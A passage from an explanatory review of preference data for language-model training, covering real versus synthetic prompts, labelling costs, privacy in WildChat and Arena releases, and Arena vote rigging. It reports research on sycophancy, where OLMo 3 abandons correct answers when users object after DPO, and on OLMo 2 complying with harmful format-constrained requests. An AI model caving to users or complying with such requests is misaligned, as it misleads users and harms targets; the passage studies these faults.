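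This result partly weakens the case for real prompts, because it suggests that invented ones can rank models just as well. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations. Models with more everyday faults may also have more of the serious ones that Petri looks for, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday faults. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was also OpenAI's. Even if the ranking is right, it doesn't show how many users will encounter a fault. Developers need prompts that resemble real use to estimate that.

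### Real prompts in tests of reward models

Researchers test reward models by checking whether they give the best answer the highest score. Many such tests reuse prompts from the benchmarks for finished chatbots. If a reward model does well on both, the shared prompts may be the reason. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) avoids this overlap by taking about 70% of its 1,865 prompts from previously unpublished WildChat conversations.

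| Subject | Prompts | Source of the prompts | How the researchers separated right from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 475 | Real users | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Real users, with a constraint added | A program checked the constraint |
| Maths | 183 | Real users | Majority vote among answers, then a check by hand |
| Safety | 450 | An existing test set | GPT-4o applied written rules, then a check by hand |
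| Staying on topic | 495 | Real users | The wrong answers respond to an altered prompt |
| Ties between right answers | 102 | The researchers | A check by hand |

The last column shows how much work remains after researchers collect real prompts. The researchers took questions from WildChat, but they had to produce new answers and establish which were right.

Leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. Part of the drop comes from the format, which compares the right answer with three wrong ones instead of one. A reward model that prefers the right answer to a single wrong one 90% of the time would prefer it to all three only 73% of the time, if its errors were independent.

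A test is more useful if it predicts how well a reward model works in practice. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the best reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse chatbots after training. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers to questions from other benchmarks, and the quality of the choices had a 0.87 correlation with RewardBench 2 scores. The scores predicted training results less well. In 17 runs of reinforcement learning, all decent reward models produced about equally good chatbots, unless the reward model came from a different line of models than the chatbot or had trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with other benchmarks, so RewardBench 2's real prompts don't fix this problem. The real prompts also can't fully explain the 0.87 correlation,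 because RewardBench 2 changed the format and subjects too.

### Finding out what preference training did

Controlled synthetic pairs can show what causes a change in a model, but they can't show which changes an ordinary preference dataset will produce or whether those changes appear when people use the model.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* examines a fault that nobody introduced deliberately. The open model OLMo 2 7B refused certain harmful requests before DPO but often complied afterwards if they also specified a format, such as spreading false information about a competitor in no more than 50 words. To find the training pairs responsible, the researchers averaged the change in the model's internal activations over 150 requests written by Grok 4, then ranked about 378,000 preference pairs by how closely the difference between their two responses matched that change. Removing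 the top 30,000 pairs and retraining cut harmful answers by 63%, and reversing their labels instead cut them by 78%.

Goodfire measured these reductions on 120 requests of the same form from LMSYS-Chat-1M, initially with 100 answers to each. The real requests are an important check because a method developed on Grok's prompts might have worked only on similar-sounding prompts. Most earlier studies of this kind planted a fault in the data and then looked for it, which is easier than tracing one that arose by accident.

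Researchers need to test a model even when they can read its training data. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied how often OLMo 3 7B abandons a correct answer when a user objects. DPO raised the rate from 12% to 32%, although the training data contained no clear example of this behaviour and only 4% of it had more than one turn. In the part of the data responsible for most of the increase, a large Qwen model wrote every chosen response and a small one, which gives in to objections far less often, wrote every rejected response. Training on that part alone produced a rate of 35%, and reversing its labels brought the rate down to 0.6%.

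An invented test suited this question better. Blank and colleagues used 1,000 multiple-choice questions and 11 scripted objections, so they knew that the model's first answer was right and that the user was wrong. Researchers can rarely tell either from a chat log. Their test can't measure how often real users object to correct answers, and therefore how many of them the fault affects.

### What ordinary chats leave out

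Catastrophic behaviour may be too rare to appear in any affordable sample. If a fault occurs once in every 1/*p* conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* replays is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a fault occurs once in ten million conversations, replaying a million conversations gives a 9.5% chance of seeing it at least once. A 95% chance takes about 30 million replays. OpenAI says its experiments can't measure faults rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Oversampling risky conversations, then correcting for it, would help with rare faults, but not with dangers that depend on new abilities, because people didn't ask the old model for things it couldn't do. OpenAI therefore still uses prompts written to provoke the worst behaviour. Malik and colleagues also took their safety prompts from an existing test set rather than from WildChat.

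Logs also don't record the right answer. They contain the old model's response and sometimes the user's reaction, but the complaints and praise in WildChat show that neither is a reliable guide. OpenAI's graders instead look for faults that are visible in the conversation or in the model's reasoning. For example, they count a fact as fabricated only if the reasoning indicates that it is untrue. A false claim passes this check if the reasoning treats it as true, so a low rate of fabrication doesn't mean that the answers are accurate.

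Replay uses only the logged instruction and the conversation before it. It discards the old reply, so it works even if the user never rated or commented on that reply. Training on preferences also needs a label for every pair of replies.

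## Which kind trains a better model for the money?

A person's label costs many times as much as a model's, so a developer learns little about how to spend a budget from comparing equal numbers of human and synthetic pairs. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee and colleagues spent the same amount on each kind and let the number of pairs differ. As far as they know, nobody had done this for preference data before.

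### What the same money buys

The experiments used three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5) and two tasks, helpful conversation and summarising Reddit posts. Each model first learned to imitate the chosen responses and was then trained with DPO on the same pairs. The human data for conversation came from HelpSteer3, HH-RLHF and the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP). The human data for summaries came from the comparisons OpenAI published in 2020, known as TL;DR. An 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model wrote the synthetic conversations, posts and responses, and a larger Qwen model chose between the responses.

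Banerjee and colleagues estimate the price of a human pair at $1.30. They base this on a 2022 Anthropic report of paying crowdworkers at least $60,000 for 39,000 to 45,000 conversations in which they tried to draw harmful answers from language models, or about $1.30 to $1.55 per conversation. They calculated the synthetic price from their models' input and output tokens at commercial rates, and got 1.02 cents per conversation pair and 1.94 cents per summary pair.

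| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic conversation pairs | Synthetic summary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | 39,200 | 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

Nearly all the money spent on the synthetic data went to judging. Writing the conversations cost about $16, while choosing between the responses cost $1,053 because the judge voted 32 times on each pair. A single vote agreed with the final majority 91.9% of the time, so a developer who used one vote per pair would pay about a twentieth of a cent per pair and get a different label for about 8% of them.

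### Fast gains, then a ceiling

Another language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, compared each trained model's answers to 2,048 test prompts with reference answers. On helpfulness, synthetic data produced most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars of spending, after which the win rate levelled off for Llama and Qwen. For Olmo, it fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget reached $1,000, and the share of answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that data from one small generator and one judge soon stops adding anything new for the model to learn. They suggest tracking unfinished answers as an easily measured warning that more training may be doing harm.

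With budgets up to $1,000, models trained on HelpSteer3 performed about as well as they had before training. At $13,000 they passed the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. No helpfulness run used a human budget between $1,000 (769 pairs) and $13,000 (10,000 pairs), so human data may have matched synthetic data anywhere in that range. According to the paper's summary, human data needs roughly a hundred times the synthetic budget, but that figure depends partly on which budgets the researchers tested.

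On summarisation, human data never matched synthetic data. Llama's best win rate was 72% with synthetic data and 59% with $13,000 of human data. Synthetic data's lower price can't fully explain the gap, because most of its gain came from the first $100, which buys about half as many pairs as the human set contained. Synthetic data was therefore also better per pair, at least by this judge's standard.

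Qwen could already summarise before any training, and a small amount of human data made it worse. Banerjee and colleagues therefore tried more budgets for this model:

| Human pairs | Cost | Qwen's win rate on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 76 | $100 | 33% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 52% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

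The first $7,000 or so spent on human labels only made this model worse, and the result in the last row is still below what synthetic data achieved for a few hundred dollars. The researchers think a few hundred examples are enough to disrupt a skill the model already has but too few to replace it.

### Mixing the two

Buying some of each sounds like a sensible compromise. The difference in price makes it an odd one, though, because even a small share of the money buys a flood of synthetic pairs. If a fraction α of the budget goes on human data, the ratio of human to synthetic pairs is

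$$\frac{n_{\text{human}}}{n_{\text{synthetic}}} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{c_{\text{synthetic}}}{c_{\text{human}}}$$

where *c* is the price of a pair. Spending 95% of $13,000 on people buys 9,500 human pairs, and the remaining $650 buys about 64,000 synthetic ones. The numbers come close to equal only when people get 99% of the money.

Banerjee and colleagues tried five splits between 95% and 99%. On average, no mixture beat the better of the two pure sources, and several did worse than both. With mixed data, Llama's summaries scored between 52% and 56%, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for synthetic data alone. The synthetic data cost at most $1,000, so a developer with $13,000 would have got a better summariser by buying only the synthetic data. Banerjee and colleagues combined the two kinds at random, without selecting the pairs that most needed human judgement,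 and they leave open whether a small amount of well-chosen human data would help.

### A human source that made models worse

Training on SHP made all three models perform worse than they did before training. In SHP, one Reddit comment counts as better than another on the same post if it was written later and still got a higher score. Banerjee and colleagues point out that scores also depend on humour, visibility and the customs of a forum. The responses are also forum comments, so a model that imitates them sounds less like an assistant. The researchers kept only four question-and-answer forums, took one pair per post and required the preferred comment to have more than twice the other's score. These restrictions did not close the gap with HelpSteer3, and the researchers conclude that the preferences themselves are probably at fault.

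An older experiment suggests that the comments are part of the problem. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) also tried SHP in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, once with its original vote-based labels and once with labels from a language model. After they corrected for length, neither version improved their model meaningfully. If the votes were the only problem, replacing them should have helped.

HH-RLHF came between SHP and HelpSteer3, even though its prompts and the test prompts came from the same collection. From worst to best, the three human sources ranked as one would expect from the quality of their responses, which were Reddit comments in SHP, outputs of Anthropic's 2022 models in HH-RLHF, and outputs of 17 newer models in HelpSteer3. HelpSteer3's conversations in this experiment also began with prompts from WildChat, so it combined real users' instructions with paid specialists' choices.

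### How far the result reaches

The experiment compares whole datasets, which differ in their prompts and responses as well as in whether a person or a model chose the preferred response. A developer can use the results to decide which of these datasets to buy, but they can't show that a model's choices make better training data than a person's. The models that wrote OpenAI's summaries were years older than the Tulu model that produced the synthetic ones, and that alone could explain much of the gap on summarisation.

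The test also suited the synthetic data. Banerjee and colleagues modelled their conversations on HH-RLHF, giving the generator a sample conversation as a guide to format and length and discarding results of unusual length. Their conversations averaged 180 tokens, the same as HH-RLHF's, while HelpSteer3's averaged 1,052. The test prompts also came from HH-RLHF, and the reference answers came from Anthropic's early models, which a current model can beat fairly easily. HelpSteer3 might have caught up sooner on long or technical requests from real users.

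Every score depends on a language model's judgments, which can be biased. Two of the researchers checked 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, one agreed with the model 72% of the time and the other 76%, while they agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summaries, they agreed with each other only 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so people may not share the judge's clear preference for summaries from the models trained on synthetic data.

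The ceiling may be due more to the generator than to synthetic data in general. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data*, had a model write its own prompts from random keywords, answer them and then improve the answers, in four rounds of 50,000 prompts. After the first round, Llama 3 8B won 10.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 22.0% when trained on UltraFeedback. After the fourth, it won 32.1%. However, the method started from 18,000 existing prompts with answers by GPT-4 Turbo, so it had a stronger teacher than Tulu 3 did.

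Banerjee and colleagues found the same pattern at every price for human data from $1.00 to $1.60, but actual prices vary much more. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), labelling a TikTok comment for hate speech cost 8.3 cents with people and 0.1 cents with GPT-5.2. Reading one comment takes far less time than holding a conversation and comparing two answers. Three to five qualified, paid people scored each pair in HelpSteer3, so replacing that data would presumably cost well over $1.30 a pair.

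### What a user's vote costs and teaches

A company whose users judge answers to their own questions pays for the extra answer and for running the service, but not for anybody's time, so none of these prices applies to it. Nobody seems to have published the cost of such a vote, but we can estimate it roughly. Suppose a visitor's prompt has 300 tokens and each of two answers has 500. At the rates Banerjee and colleagues used for their Qwen judge, $0.29 per million tokens read and $0.59 per million written, the two answers cost about 0.08 cents. If one visitor in ten votes, each vote costs about 0.8 cents, slightly less than a synthetic pair with 32 judgements. Larger models cost many times more, and this estimate excludes staff, moderation and the work of attracting visitors. Still, for a service that already has users, the cost of a real preference is closer to the synthetic figure than to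 $1.30.

The best evidence on how training on such votes affects a model is older. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained the same 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model on each of 14 preference datasets, including two releases from Chatbot Arena, and tested the resulting models in six areas. The last column below is calculated from their published scores and leaves out safety.

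| Training data | Who chose | Pairs | Instruction following | Safety | Average | Average without safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 44.2 | 91.8 | 56.8 | 49.8 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | Visitors | 20,465 | 50.8 | 67.3 | 54.7 | 52.2 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | Visitors | 34,269 | 50.7 | 58.1 | 51.5 | 50.2 |
| HelpSteer | Annotators | 9,270 | 45.2 | 92.5 | 58.0 | 51.1 |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 158,530 | 45.4 | 93.1 | 58.1 | 51.1 |
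| Nectar | A model | 180,099 | 47.8 | 93.1 | 59.2 | 52.5 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 52.8 | 91.9 | 61.0 | 54.8 |

UltraFeedback was the best of the 14 datasets, and Ivison and colleagues recommend synthetic data with separate scores for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Arena's two sets of votes had the lowest averages, almost entirely because of low safety scores. With safety excluded, the 2023 votes ranked third, behind two much larger synthetic datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar. They improved instruction following much more than the data from annotators and crowdworkers did. The larger 2024 release did less well, mainly because the model's coding score dropped by about seven points.

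The damage to safety also depends on the training method. When Ivison and colleagues trained a reward model on the 2023 votes and then applied PPO, the safety score was 79.4 instead of 67.3. A developer could presumably recover more by correcting the votes against refusals, as Movva and colleagues later did for a reward model.

### Changing only the labels

An experiment has to keep the prompts and responses the same to show whether a person's choice is more useful for training than a model's. Lee and colleagues ran such an experiment at Google in 2023. They took OpenAI's summary comparisons and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, trained one reward model on the original human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2, and used each to train a smaller PaLM 2 model. PaLM 2 judged each pair in both orders, and they averaged the results to reduce the effect of order. Human raters then assessed the trained models.

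| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on AI labels, against no preference training | 71% | 63% |
| Trained on human labels, against no preference training | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 52% |

Neither result in the last row differs significantly from 50%. People rated 88% of answers as harmless after training on AI labels, 76% after training on human labels and 64% before training on either. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Combining both kinds brought no improvement over human labels alone, which agrees with the later result on mixing.

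If human and model labels are worth about the same on summaries, newer responses probably account for most of the advantage that Banerjee and colleagues found for synthetic data on that task. This isn't certain, because the two studies used different models and judges. The finding that the labels are worth about the same also applies to average quality, not to the questions on which people disagree.

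### What better responses add

In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) improved a preference dataset one part at a time. They trained Tulu 3 8B with DPO on 14,000 pairs, used instructions from ShareGPT and had Llama 3.1 70B score the responses from 0 to 9. The table shows the average over five benchmarks as they added each change to the previous ones.

| Change | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
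| Before preference training | 34.03 | |
| Ordinary pairs, with a judge that compares two responses | 40.37 | +6.34 |
| The judge scores one response at a time | 42.15 | +1.78 |
| The two scores differ by a moderate amount | 42.60 | +0.45 |
| The chosen response scores at least 8 | 43.96 | +1.36 |
| One response comes from the model in training, the other from another model | 44.61 | +0.65 |
| Different models score about equally well on the instruction | 45.68 | +1.07 |

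The three changes to the responses add 2.46 points in total, compared with 1.78 from better scoring and 1.07 from better instructions. The order of the steps affects these figures, since a change made late has less left to improve. He and colleagues also didn't compare human labels with AI ones, or real instructions with invented ones. But their results show that a developer can gain about five points without paying for human labels or a larger dataset.

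One of their tests shows a risk of building pairs from chat logs. When every chosen response came from another model and every rejected one came from the model being trained, that model's average on three benchmarks fell from 16.9 before training to 15.9. Training on a balanced mixture gave 29.4. He and colleagues explain that DPO on the unbalanced pairs teaches the model to avoid its own way of writing, whatever the quality of the answer. A company would create the same pattern if it paired its chatbot's disliked replies with a stronger model's rewrites and trained the same chatbot on them.

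### Changing only the prompts

Two studies vary little besides the source of the instructions, and they disagree. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Ma, Mizuki and colleagues, 2025) compared first messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M with prompts that a model had generated by the Magpie method. The study had the same Llama or Gemma model answer both sets, then trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate the answers. With 49,052 examples of each kind, the trained model scored 6.20 on MT-Bench with the real prompts and 5.61 with the generated ones. With 200,000 of each and Gemma's answers, the scores were 6.50 and 5.82.

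This training was supervised and used no preference pairs. Ma and colleagues also used only the highest-scoring answers from about 453,000, which may have favoured the real prompts. A model trained to imitate the best original answers in LMSYS-Chat-1M scored 4.15, while one trained to imitate new answers to instructions from the same collection scored 6.82. Replacing the old answers thus raised the score about four times as much as using real prompts did.

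In *CoT-Self-Instruct*, Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) ran the test with DPO. They took 5,000 prompts from each source, generated 64 responses to each prompt with Llama 3.1 8B, and used a reward model to pick the preference pairs. In the older Self-Instruct method, a model reads a few example prompts and writes another. In the new method, it first lists what two examples have in common and plans the new prompt. Each score is the average of four win rates, from AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard with two judges each. Llama 3.1 8B scored 27.1 before the DPO training.

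| Source of the prompts | All prompts | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat users | 46.8 | 50.7 |
| A model, by Self-Instruct | 47.4 | 49.1 |
| A model, by the new method | 53.9 | 54.7 |

The filter drops prompts to which the model sometimes gives a very poor answer, and it helped the real prompts most. Yu and colleagues attribute this to noise in human data. But their synthetic prompts were also based on real ones, using as examples 4,000 WildChat prompts that had already passed such a filter. The researchers also generated 32 candidates for every synthetic prompt they kept in the filtered version, which isn't possible with a fixed log of real prompts. This suggests that a model can write better prompts than real users if it has a good sample of real prompts to work from. Ma and colleagues' synthetic prompts weren't based on such a sample, which may be why they did worse than real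 ones.

Developers of open models now mix both kinds. *Olmo 3* (2025) limited WildChat to 35% of the prompts for preference training and gave a reason in a footnote: "If you read Wildchat prompts for a month, you would too." It also found that adding more programming prompts lowered the model's programming scores.

### Sending the hard cases to people

Simple mixtures spend most of the human budget on pairs that a model would have labelled correctly. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, describe a way to find the others:

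1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels.
2. The reward model scores the same pairs again. Where it strongly agrees with GPT-4o's label, the label stays.
3. Where it strongly disagrees, the method reverses the label without asking anyone.
4. People label pairs from the doubtful region in between. Their labels count several times over in the next round of training, and the process repeats.

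On HH-RLHF, this raised the reward model's accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels for 6% of the pairs. The improved reward models then labeled whole datasets, and a small Qwen model was trained on each with DPO. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the trained model's answers with those it gave before DPO.

| Source of the labels | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
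| GPT-4o, with 6–7% human labels at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% human labels on hard cases | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

At $1.30 a label, labeling all of HH-RLHF's 161,000 pairs would cost about $209,000, and labeling 6% of them would cost about $12,600. The smaller amount is roughly the budget at which human data became competitive for Banerjee and colleagues, but here it would pay to correct a dataset 16 times larger.

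However, the "human" labels in this experiment were partly determined by a reward model. Xu and colleagues used archived labels rather than collecting new ones, and reversed 25% of those in HH-RLHF and 20% of those for summaries because they conflicted with a reward model's predictions. This should make the labels easier for another reward model to learn. With the original labels, the "people only" model won just 51.0% on HH-RLHF. The margin over full human labelling on summaries is also small enough that chance could explain it. The advantage of targeted labels over random ones on HH-RLHF is better supported, because both used the same corrected labels and the same amount of human work.

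People also label better with a model's help. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) checks several labelling methods against choices that people had carefully verified. People working without language models matched the verified choice 81% of the time on one group of tasks and 76% on another. A language model guided by human labels, including examples similar to the pair being labelled, matched it 93% and 84% of the time. The difference was greatest on questions with objective answers, where a model can look up facts that a tired annotator would miss.

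How much human work to buy depends on how often the model is wrong. *ACT as Human* (2025), which covers labelling tasks other than preferences, sets the share of labels for people to check at the model's error rate plus a margin for errors the search misses. An extra 10% nearly eliminated the loss in training quality on four of six datasets. By that rule, people would need to check at least a quarter of the pairs in HH-RLHF, where GPT-4o is about 75% accurate. Xu and colleagues needed only 6% because their reward model also applied each correction to similar pairs. Newer statistical work reported by Liu and colleagues gives conditions under which many biased AI labels and a few good human ones are enough to recover what people prefer.

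## What privacy, consent and manipulation problems come with users' data?

Votes and chats from real users are cheap to collect because people provide them in exchange for free use of a chatbot. WildChat and Arena, the two largest public sources, differ in the terms they offered users and in the steps their publishers took to protect users before releasing the data.

### What users agreed to

WildChat's users could talk to ChatGPT without an account after accepting an agreement on how researchers would collect, use and share their conversations. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), they had to consent twice. Their consent doesn't cover the people they write about. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) quotes a message reporting that a named business contact has accepted a price, and a letter of recommendation that includes a student's mark. Presumably neither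 the contact nor the student consented. Mireshghallah and colleagues also object that ShareGPT, which supplied many of HelpSteer3's prompts, was collected without users' consent.

Visitors to Arena give up more. Under Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement* (2026), they still own their prompts but grant the company a perpetual, irrevocable licence to use, adapt, distribute and earn money from them. Arena's *Privacy Policy* (2025) lets the company share prompts and votes with model developers to improve their products, and publish users' data, including personal information. Arena also collects data on whether visitors highlight or copy an answer. In its FAQ, Arena promises to de-identify anything it shares. It also says it doesn't release full conversation logs, but the July 2025 release has a field for the whole conversation.

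These documents took effect after that release, which covers votes from April to July 2025, so they don't show what those voters had accepted. LMArena's *Privacy Policy* (2025) has the same clauses, but it dates from September and doesn't show this either.

### What the publishers removed and what remained

WildChat's creators used Microsoft's Presidio software, a name-recognition tool and their own rules to mask names, phone numbers, email addresses, card numbers and web links in about ten languages. They published each IP address only as a hash, a code that replaces it. *WildChat 4.8M Full*, a copy of the larger release's dataset description, also lists manual changes and a scan for secrets such as access keys.

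For the first Arena release, LMSYS (2023) tried to drop every conversation that contained personal details, but kept many toxic ones for safety research. Suh and Chang found name placeholders in 28.2% of LMSYS-Chat-1M's conversations, but redaction marks in only 0.8% of WildChat's. They list no such marks for Arena's July 2025 release, and LMArena didn't describe any redaction when it announced the data. The release could still have been filtered, because dropping whole conversations, as LMSYS did in 2023, would leave no marks.

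WildChat's users revealed more than its low figure suggests. Mireshghallah and colleagues sampled 5,000 English conversations, one per internet address, and ran a commercial Microsoft detector on the text that Presidio had already cleaned. It flagged personal details in over 70% of queries, mostly names of people and organisations. This overstates the danger, because many of the names may belong to fictional characters and the detector sometimes mistook code for web addresses or organisations. The rarer types of detail were more worrying. Nearly all the email, postal and internet addresses it flagged were correctly labelled, and many belonged to real people. One conversation contained a real passport number. Most of the strings flagged as bank account numbers were access keys for online services, and none was a bank account number.

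Such software also misses sensitive information that isn't a name or number. For example, it has nothing to detect in a question about how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk. Mireshghallah and colleagues used GPT-4 to look for sensitive subjects of this kind, such as drug use and sexual preferences, and found them in almost 15% of queries. WildChat may have more such queries than other services, because people could use it without an account and may have gone there to hide what they were doing.

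The researchers reported their findings to WildChat's creators, who then removed more data. The creators also redact data when a user asks, according to *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026). Nobody seems to have repeated the measurement since, so the current rate is unknown.

Masking names doesn't stop researchers from linking one person's conversations through the hashed addresses or, as Shi and colleagues note, through browser details. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* links chats from different addresses that seem to belong to one user. It doesn't try to identify anyone, but once chats are linked, a name in one can reveal who wrote the others. *PromptPrint* (2026) tests whether people's style of prompting can identify them, using 20 prompts from each of 1,034 WildChat users. The paper describes the data as free of personal information because the identities are hashed, but hashing an address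 doesn't remove personal information from the text of a conversation.

*The Garden of Forking Prompts* publishes its data in a form that other researchers must complete from the official WildChat release, so the completed data should exclude conversations that WildChat has deleted. Deleting a conversation from WildChat doesn't remove it from copies people already downloaded, or undo its use in models they already trained.

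### Who may train on the data

Both WildChat releases carry the Open Data Commons Attribution License, and Stanford AIMS Lab lists Arena's July 2025 release under the Creative Commons Attribution licence. Either licence lets anyone, including a company, train on the data if they credit the source. But the Open Data Commons licence covers only rights in the database as a whole, so it doesn't settle privacy or copyright claims over individual conversations. The companies whose models wrote the answers may also restrict use of those answers, which is one reason to replace ChatGPT's text, as HelpSteer3 did. Arena's terms forbid scraping the site, so outsiders can train only on the data it releases.

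### Synthetic pairs made from private preferences

A company could instead keep its users' text private and publish synthetic pairs that reflect their preferences. Gao and Yang (2026), in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, describe a method for this called DPPrefSyn. Differential privacy guarantees that changing any one entry in a dataset has only a limited effect on the probability of any result:

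$$\Pr[A(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[A(D')\in S]+\delta$$

Here *A* is the algorithm, *D* and *D′* are datasets that differ in one entry, and *S* is any set of possible outputs. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance, set here to one divided by the number of pairs. Ignoring δ, one entry can multiply the probability of a result by at most 1.6 when ε is 0.5, 7.4 when it is 2, and nearly 3,000 when it is 8. Each entry is one preference pair, so people who contribute many pairs get weaker protection. For someone with ten pairs, an ε of 0.5 becomes 5, and the maximum factor rises from 1.6 to 148.

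The method has three steps:

1. Turn the instruction and each response into a vector, and subtract the rejected response's vector from the chosen one's. Compress the differences to 20 numbers each and sort them into five clusters of similar preferences, using differentially private versions of both procedures.
2. Train a simple reward model on each cluster, limiting the influence of each pair and adding random noise during training.
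3. Take public prompts and have a language model write five responses to each. Pick a cluster at random, with larger clusters more likely, and use its reward model to choose the best and worst responses. Drop the pair if their scores are too close.

The resulting pairs contain no private text, and a developer can train any number of models on them without weakening the guarantee. Gao and Yang used public datasets as stand-ins for private ones and trained Pythia, a small open model, first by imitation and then with DPO. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answers to the chosen responses in the test data.

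| Training data | OpenAssistant | HH-RLHF | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 12.1% | 11.6% |
| Real pairs, no privacy | 8.2% | 38.7% | 64.5% |
| Real pairs, ε = 2 | 6.2% | 37.0% | 62.0% |
| Synthetic pairs, no privacy | 12.4% | 57.5% | 72.2% |
| Synthetic pairs, ε = 2 | 11.0% | 56.5% | 68.5% |
| Synthetic pairs, ε = 0.5 | 9.9% | 55.1% | 67.5% |

The strongest privacy setting lowers the synthetic data's scores by about 2.5 points on the first two tasks and 4.7 on summaries. The synthetic data still beats real data, but the synthetic responses probably explain much of this lead. On HH-RLHF with an ε of 2, a model trained just to imitate the chosen synthetic responses reached 55.2%, and DPO added only 1.3 points.

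In another test, Gao and Yang varied the model that wrote the responses. With an ε of 4, Llama 3 8B scored 60.3% when trained on responses from a Qwen model and 42.3% on responses from a Llama model, compared with 59.1% on real pairs without privacy. The Llama-written pairs did worse than real ones for two of the three models Gao and Yang trained. The choice of generator can affect scores much more than adding privacy does. Gao and Yang report that their method still beats private training on real pairs when both use the same prompts or the same generator.

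They also tried to work out from the trained models which pairs had been in the private data. Given one pair that had been and one that hadn't, their attack ranked them correctly 62% to 70% of the time for models trained on real pairs with an ε of 4. For models trained on synthetic pairs, it was right about 51% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The synthetic result was about the same without the privacy noise, so replacing the text was enough to defeat this attack, but the noise matters as protection against stronger ones.

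### False votes

Arena hides the models' names until after the vote, but someone who recognises a model's style can vote for it whatever it writes. Suppose a model has won half of 3,000 votes against opponents of equal strength. Another 100 false wins would raise its win rate to 51.6% and its Arena rating by about 11 points. That can move it up a few places in the ranking when several models have similar ratings.

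*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) compares two strategies for raising a target model's ranking. In the first, the attacker votes dishonestly only when the target appears. In the second, the attacker also rigs votes between other models, which raised the target's ranking more than twice as far. Those extra votes affect the target because the site estimates all the ratings together, so a false defeat for a close rival also helps the target.

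The paper proposes a filter that uses past votes to estimate each model's chance of winning and deletes votes that seem too unlikely. If model A should beat model B 90% of the time and the threshold is 80%, the filter deletes every vote for B. That stops some crude rigging, but it also deletes the 10% of honest votes that B should win.

Arena's terms forbid bad-faith or excessive votes, payment for votes, automated access and holding more than one account. These rules help only if Arena can detect violations.

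### Private testing and The Leaderboard Illusion

Companies can also gain an advantage without any false votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million Arena votes and 243 models and found that a few companies could test many unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. If 27 equally good versions had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. The version of Llama 4 that first ranked near the top of Arena also wasn't the one Meta released to the public.

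The same companies received more data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. They base this on the share of comparisons each company's models took part in. A model from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, about ten times the highest rate for the non-profit Allen Institute for AI.

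When researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena-Hard's prompts come from Arena, so the result shows that the data prepares a model for Arena's users, but not that it improves the model in general. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they acknowledge this interest.

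Arena defends private testing in its FAQ by arguing that companies always try many versions before a release and that its site lets the public take part. It adds a score to the leaderboard only if the company releases that model, whereas Singh and colleagues want every score published and a limit on private versions, such as three at a time. LMSYS (2024) had publicly announced that developers could ask for early access to votes on their own models, and promised to include those votes in a later public release.

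### What this means for training on votes

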